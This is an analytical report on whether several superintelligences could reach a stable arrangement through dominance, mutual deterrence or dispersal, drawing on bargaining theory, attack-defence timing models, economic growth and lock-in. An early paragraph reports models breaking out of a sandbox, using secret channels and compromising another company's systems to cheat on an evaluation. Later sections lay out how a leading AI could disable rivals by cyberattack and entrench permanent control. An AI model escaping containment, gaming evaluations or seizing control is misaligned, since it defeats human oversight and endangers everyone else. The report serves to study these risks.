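# Dominance, mutual assured destruction and dispersal: three ways several superintelligences might reach a stable arrangement

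## What it means for several superintelligences to be in a stable arrangement

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several developers might build one at about the same time, though most discussion has assumed that a single superintelligence will end up in control of everything. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) traces this assumption through the older literature on AI safety and through current talk of an AI race whose winner keeps the lead for good. The philosopher Goldstein and co-authors call the question of how many superintelligences to expect the polarity problem. If the answer is more than one, the next question is what could keep them from fighting until one is left.

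Here, an actor is a superintelligence, or a group of people and machines that directs one, acting as a unit. A government with its own AI project would count, and so would a company, or an AI system that no human controls any more. "Acting as a unit" is an idealisation. OpenAI, for example, did not act as a unit in July 2026. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, recalls that its models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) that month, communicated over secret channels and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation.

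Three arrangements might keep such actors from fighting. Under dominance, one actor, called a singleton, can stop any other from challenging it. An example is a state whose superintelligence can find and disable every rival project before it becomes dangerous. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), every actor can ruin any attacker even after being struck first. Two actors could do this if each had hidden weapons able to survive a surprise attack and wreck the other's data centres. Under dispersal, actors, or the parts of each actor, are so far apart that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Actors settled around different stars might be in that position. The three ideas come from separate bodies of writing on singletons, nuclear strategy and the settlement of space, and they can overlap.

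The question matters in late 2026 because several developers are close together at the frontier and hold stronger models than they release. A close race makes a single winner less likely, since a leader with rivals a few months behind has little time to turn its lead into control. Secrecy makes the developers' relative positions harder to judge, and AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out. Rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead.

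### Two tests of stability

In this report, an arrangement is stable if no superintelligence gains by attacking another, and if this remains true after an accident, a new weapon, the arrival of another superintelligence or a change in one superintelligence's goals.

Many arrangements would pass the incentive test but fail the shock test. Two actors may both have good reason to hold back and still go to war over a false alarm, and the danger grows as they hand more decisions to fast machines and leave less time to check. A new weapon can undo a balance that rested on the old ones. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that advanced AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, on which nuclear retaliation now depends. A newcomer can upset a stable relationship between two actors, because each must now consider which of them the third will join. Goals could also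 shift, so an actor content with its share today may not be content with it later. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes two ways this could happen in a world of many AIs: competition may reward systems that spend everything on their own growth, and the goals of systems that keep learning from one another may drift.

How long an arrangement must last to count as stable is partly a choice. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay on how the power shifts caused by AI might settle, counts a world without a dominant nation as a stable outcome if it lasts at least until the end of this century. An actor that expects to exist for millions of years might require a much longer period.

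Peace does not guarantee stability. The great powers of Europe were at peace in the spring of 1914 and at war by August. Hostile actors can still be in a stable arrangement, spying on each other, haggling and building weapons for decades without any of them having reason to strike.

A stable arrangement is also not necessarily a good one, since superintelligences might settle their differences at everyone else's expense. A tyranny that nobody can overthrow passes both tests. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* warns that a single dominant power could turn into "stable authoritarianism". It also lists the destruction or disempowerment of humanity as a third stable outcome, alongside one dominant power and several balanced ones. Its author thinks this third outcome is the most likely, at about 58%, though the figure is the product of a few personal guesses.

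### Why rational actors fight at all

Superintelligences might be expected to avoid war, because war destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some settlement should leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made precise the puzzle of why wars still happen. Suppose that two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, at a cost of $20 to each, for an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits form a bargaining range, which exists because fighting is costly. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed every deal in that range, not just why fighting looked attractive.

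The argument assumes that the actors are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they like a guaranteed half of what is at stake at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thought this was a safe assumption about national leaders, who normally want to keep what they have, but it may not hold for a machine. Even if it does, bargaining can fail for three reasons.

The first is private information. If both states in the example feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. They could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate and knows that the other does too. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not change Russia's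 estimate by talking, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

The case applies rather well to AI. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to superintelligence, notes that satellites can help to estimate a rival's data-centre capacity but reveal little about its algorithms. A cyberweapon built on an unknown software flaw is most effective while the target does not know of the flaw, so revealing it during negotiations would weaken it. Some disagreements about strength arise because analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Superintelligences might do this less, but they would still have secrets and reasons to keep them.

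A commitment problem is the inability of an actor to bind itself to keep a promise once it has grown stronger. Here both sides may know everything about each other and fight anyway. Suppose that a rival's chance of winning a war is q₁ today and will rise to q₂ tomorrow. The rival would gladly promise to go on behaving as though it were weak, but tomorrow it will have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's model the declining side attacks at once if

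δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. What drives the attack is the poor peace that the declining side would have to accept later; it need not expect an invasion. The formula has an unpleasant consequence for long-lived actors. As δ approaches 1, which is to say as the actor becomes very patient, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and almost any expected rise in the rival's strength becomes a reason to strike now. Patience, which usually helps cooperation, does the opposite here.

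Superintelligence could make a country's rise in power very steep. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* says that a country which develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take complete control if it chooses. By definition, nobody could then hold that country to treaties it had already signed. A rising power can soften this problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European states did when they let neighbours make compensating gains. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI may itself make binding commitments easier.

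The remaining cause is goods that cannot be divided. If only one prince can sit on a throne, there may be no possible compromise. Fearon found this the least convincing of the three causes, since rivals can usually pay each other off, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Actors could divide energy, computing power and territory well enough, and they could draw lots for sole control, which is indivisible. But the loser would still be armed and would have to honour the result, which is again a commitment problem.

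### The offence-defence balance

Technology and geography strongly affect how tempting an attack is. The offence-defence balance measures how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis separated two questions about it. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force. If it takes less, actors can make themselves safe without frightening their neighbours, and arms races tend to die down. The second is whether, given the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to wait.

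Timing bears most directly on stability. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not solve this, because a dead man cannot retaliate in the next round. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first now wins three times in four. An attack is then worth $55 to either side ($75 less $20), and no division of the $100 gives both sides that much. There are still deals that both prefer to war, but none is self-enforcing.

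Fearon doubted that such an extreme case often arises between states. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first brought a large advantage, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. In the milder, more common case, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, but war also requires some other cause. It is hard to tell whether superintelligences would stay within the milder case, partly because people have badly misjudged the balance between attack and defense in the past. The leaders of 1914 expected a short, decisive war like Bismarck's, but trenches and machine guns favored the defender.

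*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that the balance in cyberspace generally favours defence, but that a superintelligence fresh from rapid self-improvement would probably be very good at breaking in. With biological weapons, the attacker would probably have to work in secret, while the defenders, with AI almost as capable, could work openly. These are one writer's hunches, but they suggest that the balance between attack and defence may differ from one kind of weapon to the next, and an attacker needs only one kind that works.

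### When an attack pays

A single inequality brings these considerations together. An attack pays when

pW − (1 − p)L − c > S

Here p is the chance of disarming the rival, W the value of sole control, L the loss from retaliation if the rival is not disarmed, c the cost of attacking, and S the value of leaving things as they are. Fearon's basic model is the case in which W is 1 and L is 0, so that a state attacks if p − c is greater than the share on offer. The inequality is crude. It has no room for a half-successful attack, for example, and it treats retaliation as certain whenever the attempt to disarm fails. But it shows where to look. Solved for p, it becomes

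p > (S + L + c) / (W + L)

The fraction on the right is the confidence in victory an attacker needs. If S and c together are at least as large as W, the fraction is 1 or more, and attacking is not worthwhile even if victory is certain. This could be true of an actor with modest goals that gets nearly all it wants from its present share. For an actor that wants as much of the universe as it can reach, W would be far larger than S.

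Fearon's causes of war also fit the formula. Private information lets the two sides hold different estimates of p and L. A commitment problem lowers S, because the value of the status quo includes whatever the rival will do once it is stronger. If the disputed good is indivisible, the rival cannot secure peace by raising S slightly.

S can also include the catastrophe that is meant to deter an attack. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence in which a failure ruins everyone, whoever caused it. Each player expects the rival to run the risk in any case, so the possible ruin lowers the value of waiting as much as the value of acting. It therefore cancels out of the comparison, and a catastrophe of any size fails to deter either player. The result depends on a race that is already under way and in which the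 winner takes nearly everything. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players who choose before the race begins can settle on restraint. In the attack inequality, then, L deters an actor only if the actor can avoid it by holding back.

Each of the three arrangements affects different terms of the inequality. Under dominance, challengers have a p near zero, so they have nothing to gain by attacking. The singleton has a p close to 1 and little retaliation to fear, so its condition for attacking is roughly W − c > S. It has no reason to attack as long as it already enjoys most of what sole control would bring. If the weaker actors hold something it wants, their safety depends entirely on its goals.

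Mutual assured destruction (MAD) makes L, the attacker's loss if its strike fails, large and certain. As L grows, the confidence an attacker needs before striking approaches 1, so a strike that would probably succeed is no longer worth the risk. This assumes that the attacker has something to lose. Gunitsky asks what a misaligned AI system could put up as collateral, given that it has no territory, population or cities, and may not mind being shut down if copies of it run elsewhere.

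Dispersal lowers p and raises c, because a strike across a great distance is harder to aim and takes more resources to send. It can also interfere with MAD. An actor that scatters copies of itself over many distant sites lowers its rivals' chance of disarming it, but it also lowers its own L, since retaliation can no longer reach everything it has. If only one side scatters, it becomes harder to attack and has less reason to refrain from attacking its rivals.

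## How one actor could come to dominate

Much of the writing on dominance uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. The concept is wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that only kept order and that people hardly noticed.

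Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, partly because bands of hunter-gatherers had given way to chiefdoms, city-states and then nation states. This trend is weak evidence, since empires have broken up as well as formed, and the number of sovereign states has grown greatly since 1945. Bostrom's other reason, which depends less on history, was that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

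Bostrom later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The term means only that the actor could dominate, so showing that it would do so requires a further argument.

### From a lead to control

The argument that the front-runner in AI will end up in control has four steps. One actor gets far ahead, because AI that improves AI makes small leads grow. It can turn its lead into control before anyone catches up. It gains more by taking control than by leaving its rivals alone. And it is united and ruthless enough to act.

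Self-improvement may not let one actor pull far ahead. Rivals use much the same methods, so if each round of improvement is harder than the last, the leader slows down first and the others narrow the gap. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* leans weakly towards this view, partly because developers have had to multiply the resources they put into their models to get each further gain of the same size.

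To dominate, the leading actor must also turn its lead in intelligence into a way to stop its rivals. The quickest way is probably a cyberattack. A superintelligence inside a rival's computers could delete every copy of the rival's model, or plant small, hard-to-trace errors in its training code. Winning elections or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take too long if the lead lasts only a few months. Technically superior powers sometimes lose, as the United States did in Vietnam, but that war is a poor guide to a contest for survival because the United States could withdraw without endangering itself.

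*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. The attack inequality explains why. A near-certain winner risks little by attacking, but if it holds back, a rival could later gain the same advantage and use it. An actor with modest aims might leave its rivals their land and wealth and only stop them from building anything that threatened it, but it would still be a singleton.

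An actor that knew it had a decisive advantage would probably use it, though it is much less certain that anyone would gain one in a close race. The usual counterexample is the United States, which alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the Americans had few bombs and could not count on a quick victory, so their advantage may not have been decisive. A superintelligence would also have no voters or allies to restrain it, unless it answered to people who did. It might still hesitate, because rivals hide their capabilities and it is hard to tell when a lead has become decisive.

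### A race between attack and defence

Goldstein and a fellow philosopher, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, model this last question using four durations. Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Lag time is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time is how long it takes, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. Defence time is how long it takes to plan and complete a defence.

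Count from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after lag time, takeoff time and defence time. The leader prevails if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack < lag + defence

Suppose the leader needs 6 months to attack, and the follower is 3 months behind and needs 4 months to build a defence. The defence is ready after 7 months, so the leader wins by a month, even though defending is quicker than attacking. If the defence takes only 2 months, it is ready after 5 and the attack fails. Neither result depends on whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years, because its length delays both actors equally.

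It is a little surprising that takeoff time cancels out, since many writers expect a fast takeoff to favour a single winner. It does so only because both actors have the same takeoff time in the model. A follower that copied the leader's methods and took off a month faster would gain as much as if it had started a month earlier. Takeoff could also matter indirectly, because an AI that is already far beyond human level when it starts to act will probably need less time to attack.

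Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible rankings of the three by length. The leader is sure to win if either the lag alone or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. In their example, the lag lasts months, attack and defence take days, and a defence takes about half as long as an attack.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
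|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader also wins some of the cases in the last two rows. But 0.90 of the 0.92 comes from cases in which the lag is longer than both the attack and the defence, so the result mostly follows from the guess that a rival will be months behind while an attack takes days. In another example, an attack takes twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as a defence, with little uncertainty about any of these, and the leader's chance falls to 0.003.

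The simple model makes eight assumptions:

- There are only two actors.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend.
- Each does so as soon as it can.
- An attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence and always fails against a finished one.
- There is only one round.
- Neither actor sees what the other has chosen before it makes its own choice.
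- They cannot strike a bargain.

The idea of an all-or-nothing attack comes from computer security and is probably the most doubtful of these. A new kind of attack can get round an old defence, even if patched flaws may stay patched, and a follower that lost half its data centres might fight on with the rest.

Even so, the model helps identify measures that would favour the follower. Developers could find and patch flaws in their systems before takeoff, which would shorten the time needed for defence. Scarce resources also help the follower, as long as they slow attack and defence in the same proportion. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower starts 51 days after the leader. The follower is ready on day 101, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack finishes on day 150, but the follower is ready on day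 126.

### When the follower can attack too

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then drop the fixed roles, so that either actor may attack, defend or get on with something else. Suppose that the follower attacks while the leader spends its time on defence. The leader has the head start, so the follower succeeds only if

attack + lag < defence

If an attack takes 6 months to prepare and the follower is 3 months behind, the follower's attack can succeed only if the leader's defence takes more than 9 months. The follower also has to survive until its attack is ready, and a leader bent on attacking would strike first. The follower will therefore usually prefer to defend. The leader has a new reason to attack, because a follower left alone may attack it.

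The two philosophers conclude that the change makes little difference, because they think a failed attack leaves the leader about as well off as a successful defence would. That would not be true if the follower could retaliate heavily.

Not knowing who is ahead matters more. An actor that suspects it may be behind is less confident that its attack will arrive in time and has more reason to fear that another actor's attack is coming, both of which favour defence. The secretive frontier developers of 2026 are in a similar position.

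Additional rivals also make dominance harder. The leader has to divide its resources among several targets and beat them all before any completes a defence. If it had an independent 0.92 chance against each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four would be about 0.72. The assumption of independence favours the rivals, however, because one flaw could bring them all down if they ran the same software.

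### Self-improvement speed against lead time

The model measures a lead in months, but what a month is worth depends on how fast AI is improving. Millidge's essay, from January 2026, makes this a condition for dominance: during self-improvement, capability must double in much less time than separates the leader from its closest competitor. If the gap is g months, capability doubles every d months, and both actors follow the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

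2^(g/d)

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of this length at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would have a model that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can (2^(3/3.6)). By this rough measure, the leader would be less than twice as capable, which does not seem like enough to take over the world.

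If capability doubled every week, it would double 13 times in the same three months, growing by a factor of about 8,000. A hundredfold advantage would require a doubling roughly every two weeks. Training a new model can take three to six months, so a leader that had to train a successor for every improvement could not come close to that pace. An AI that improved the software around its model, or kept learning while in use, might improve in shorter cycles.

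A three-month lead also stays worth a factor of 1.8 for as long as the doubling time is constant. It becomes more valuable only if progress speeds up, as it has been doing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, one of the leading developers. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. If the doubling time fell by half, to 1.8 months, the same lead would be worth a factor of about 3.2.

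*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a three-link loop through which the acceleration could feed on itself: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first link. The second is less secure, because researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. The twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would already have stopped progress from accelerating, but a shortage could still limit the acceleration later. Davidson considers a runaway loop more likely than before but still far from inevitable.

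Secrecy helps a leader keep whatever it gains from such a loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers.

### Why task length is not a measure of power

The factor of 1.8 compares the lengths of tasks that AIs can complete. Task length ranks models fairly well, but the size of the gap between two models has no fixed meaning, so an actor whose AI completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as powerful. An AI might become able to break into a rival's data centre after a small improvement, or gain nothing of military use from a large one.

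METR's tasks also come largely from software work, where a computer can often check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was strongest in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. METR's newer tests include some harder-to-check work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a campaign against a rival superintelligence would probably require similar hard-to-check judgement as well as code.

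The scale also depends on how long the tasks take people, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. In a comparison of leader and follower, an error that scales both scores equally cancels out of the ratio, and a 10% change in doubling time only moves the factor of 1.8 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

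A different criticism does affect the ratio. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If task lengths double more slowly in real work than in the tests, a three-month lead gives a ratio below 1.8.

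Task length also doesn't measure how many copies of a model an actor can run, or what factories, weapons and energy those copies can use. An actor with the second-best AI might well be stronger than the actor with the best one if it had ten times the computing power.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor might also become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Other countries could hardly challenge one that produced more than 99% of the world's output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leader in AI could reach that point. The leader would not gain on the others if they all grew at the same constant rate, such as 2% a year. But AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so its growth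 could speed up as its economy got bigger.

A simple version of the argument uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to size, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Take two economies, one twice as large as the other, that start out growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger is 6 times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it is about 51 times. A year later the formula gives the larger economy an infinite output. Physical limits would stop growth well before that, but perhaps not before the smaller economy had become insignificant.

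If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow as a single economy, so the leader has to be bigger than all of them together. The United States produces about 25% of world output and would first have to pass 50%. Forethought considers this plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

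A leader that stopped trading would lose suppliers it needs. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, for example. The rest of the world could also ally with the firms that the leader had cut off. But the leader could withdraw gradually, or accept a temporary loss that it would soon recover if its economy were doubling every year.

The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle, and Forethought is least sure about it. Followers can copy in months what the leader took years to discover. They can also learn from any product the leader's companies sell, and those companies would have strong reasons to sell. A German manufacturer could hire American AI to redesign its factory, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block profitable sales across its whole economy. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow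 the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology at home. It thinks this effort would most likely take the form of an alliance that extends existing export controls on AI chips.

A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that copying is less of a threat to the leader, because spies and engineers work at human speed and a country deep in an intelligence explosion would not. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. The second condition would require a lot of restraint from its neighbours.

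A single company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country, but it would start with very little physical capital. Forethought imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's stock of machines would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AI reaches human level, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. A later note in the essay raises the company's chances somewhat, because AI might already be well past human level when the industrial expansion begins.

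Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated the contest between a leading and a following economy. The model tracks how far apart they are in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use yields lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying works in the other direction and closes the gaps. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the gaps widen if

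βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how much the AI improves through use, ρ is how much improving the AI increases its use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would shrink if left alone. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are 0.2. The product of β and ρ (0.81) is then greater than the product of the λs (0.04), so the leader pulls away.

About a fifth of the simulated races ended with the follower catching up. Between 39% and 62% produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on how quickly capital moved and how long the initial head start lasted. A longer head start hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. These percentages depend on the very wide ranges from which Sytsma drew the model's numbers, so they are not forecasts and are less informative than the causes of the gaps.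 In 96% of the hundredfold cases, AI was speeding up its own improvement. Wider use and reinvestment rarely produced such a gap without this.

Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. Sytsma finds that a follower does much better by acting while the gap is small than by making a larger effort later. Peaceful growth could therefore provoke a war. A country that expects to become insignificant within ten years faces the commitment problem Fearon described, and has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader while it still can.

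## Whether dominance would last

Suppose one actor has become dominant, by a quick attack or by outgrowing everyone else. A challenger from outside could still bring it down, or it could split into factions. Its goals could also drift, which would leave it in power but no longer safe for anyone who relied on its restraint.

Human regimes have usually fallen to foreign enemies or to their own soldiers. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing, so a lasting singleton would need more than an immortal ruler.

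### The case for permanence

The fullest argument that dominance could last is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in happens when some feature of the long-run future, such as human extinction or a singleton whose values never change, goes from quite uncertain to much more certain. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let an institution pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

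The first part of the argument is that an institution could preserve its memory by comparing digital copies and correcting errors by majority vote. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, a vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold. If the copies are stored in many different places, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all. The institution could also store the whole mind that first interpreted its constitution and restart it to put a new case to it, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing.

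The second part is about obedience. Rulers depend on soldiers and officials, who have their own interests and sometimes stage coups. AI systems that shared the institution's goals could do all of these people's work. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Such an institution could also afford to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI guard for one person would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so the same guard might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year by 2032. The guards would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power,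 and from leaving to settle space on their own.

The institution would not need all of this on the first day. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%.

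Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is feasible, and only under demanding conditions. The institution must already have uncontested military and economic dominance, and must want to keep it. Someone must also have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, at least for AI of roughly human ability. Even then, an alien civilisation with equal or greater power could arrive, though probably not for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that the institution could store its goals and fight off challengers, but less confident that it could keep those goals from drifting.

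### Drift and internal splits

Error correction protects a file from damage, but it does not stop an AI's goals from changing. An AI has to learn to govern a changing world, and learning may alter its goals if they depend on what it knows, as human values seem to. Two copies that govern different regions will learn different things, so their goals may diverge.

An institution could guard against this drift by resetting its AIs often, or by having copies with less experience supervise those with more. It could also have many copies decide each hard question by majority vote. A vote removes random drift but not drift that the copies share, so if the same new argument persuades all of them, the vote will confirm the change. The institution might then keep its AIs away from such arguments, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology.

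Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, thinks that an AI's parts would never betray it, because they have the same interests as the whole. This is true only while the parts' goals stay the same, and only if those goals are impersonal. Two exact copies of a selfish man, for example, would each want the same house for himself. Finnveden and colleagues see this as a problem for singletons built from emulations of human brains, and they expect newly designed AI to be easier to unify.

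Size might cause trouble even without selfishness. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads across the stars, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes the best use of what it has. Beyond some size, delays and noise in communication make an expanding civilisation less efficient. Ćirković thinks neglecting such limits helped bring down every historical empire, though he calls his historical evidence the weakest part of his case.

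The comparison with empires is only partly convincing. A Roman governor might keep the taxes, raise an army and march on Rome, but an AI governor that shared the centre's goals would not want to. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that copies of an AGI loyal to one person could therefore run far larger organisations than people can. *What fully automated firms will look like* adds that the copies could pass on everything they know, so that a firm of millions would look like a single mind from outside. But even a loyal governor may know things that the centre does not, and may have to act before it can explain them.

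The centre could give its agents little freedom, for example by sending out machines that store their instructions in memory nothing can rewrite and regularly erase whatever else they have learned. These machines would be very reliable but rather stupid, and would do badly in situations their designers had not foreseen. A singleton with no rivals could tolerate the waste. If it met an alien civilisation, or a colony that had escaped and gone on learning, it might lose its dominance because of the same caution. It could also stop its own research too early and fail to develop a way to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

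### How the speed of light limits central control

On a single planet, an order can reach any part of a singleton in a fraction of a second. But a colony four light years away that asks for instructions would wait at least eight years for an answer, and one on the far side of the galaxy would wait more than 100,000 years.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper about finding aliens by their waste heat, concludes that a civilisation spread over many stars would become a collection of separate cultures with a common origin. A conqueror could not hope to rule colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. For a machine that does not age, the better comparison is between the communication delay and how quickly a colony changes. Fast thinking makes control harder, because colony AIs that think a thousand times faster than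 people would do 8,000 years' worth of human thinking while waiting eight years for a reply.

Between galaxies, the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off contact altogether. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages a colony could exchange with home before that happens. A ship travels at a fraction v of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance R, and n messages then pass back and forth, one after another. The journey and the messages all draw on the same budget:

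R/v + nR = R_max

R_max is about 16.6 billion light years, the farthest that light leaving today could ever get, measured on a scale that ignores later expansion. Solving for R gives

R = vR_max / (1 + vn)

A ship that never stopped would get as far as vR_max. A new colony can therefore exchange at least n messages in 1/(1 + vn)³ of the civilisation's final volume. For one message (n = 1) and ships close to the speed of light, this is one eighth, so seven eighths of the civilisation could never report home. Even at 26% of the speed of light, half of it could not. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70 messages. Within our own group of galaxies, which gravity holds together, there is no such limit.

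A singleton could avoid the problem by staying small. Olson notes that an AI concerned only with its home region would gain nothing from colonies that could never send anything back. One that only wanted to outlive the Sun could settle a few neighbouring stars and accept delays of a few years.

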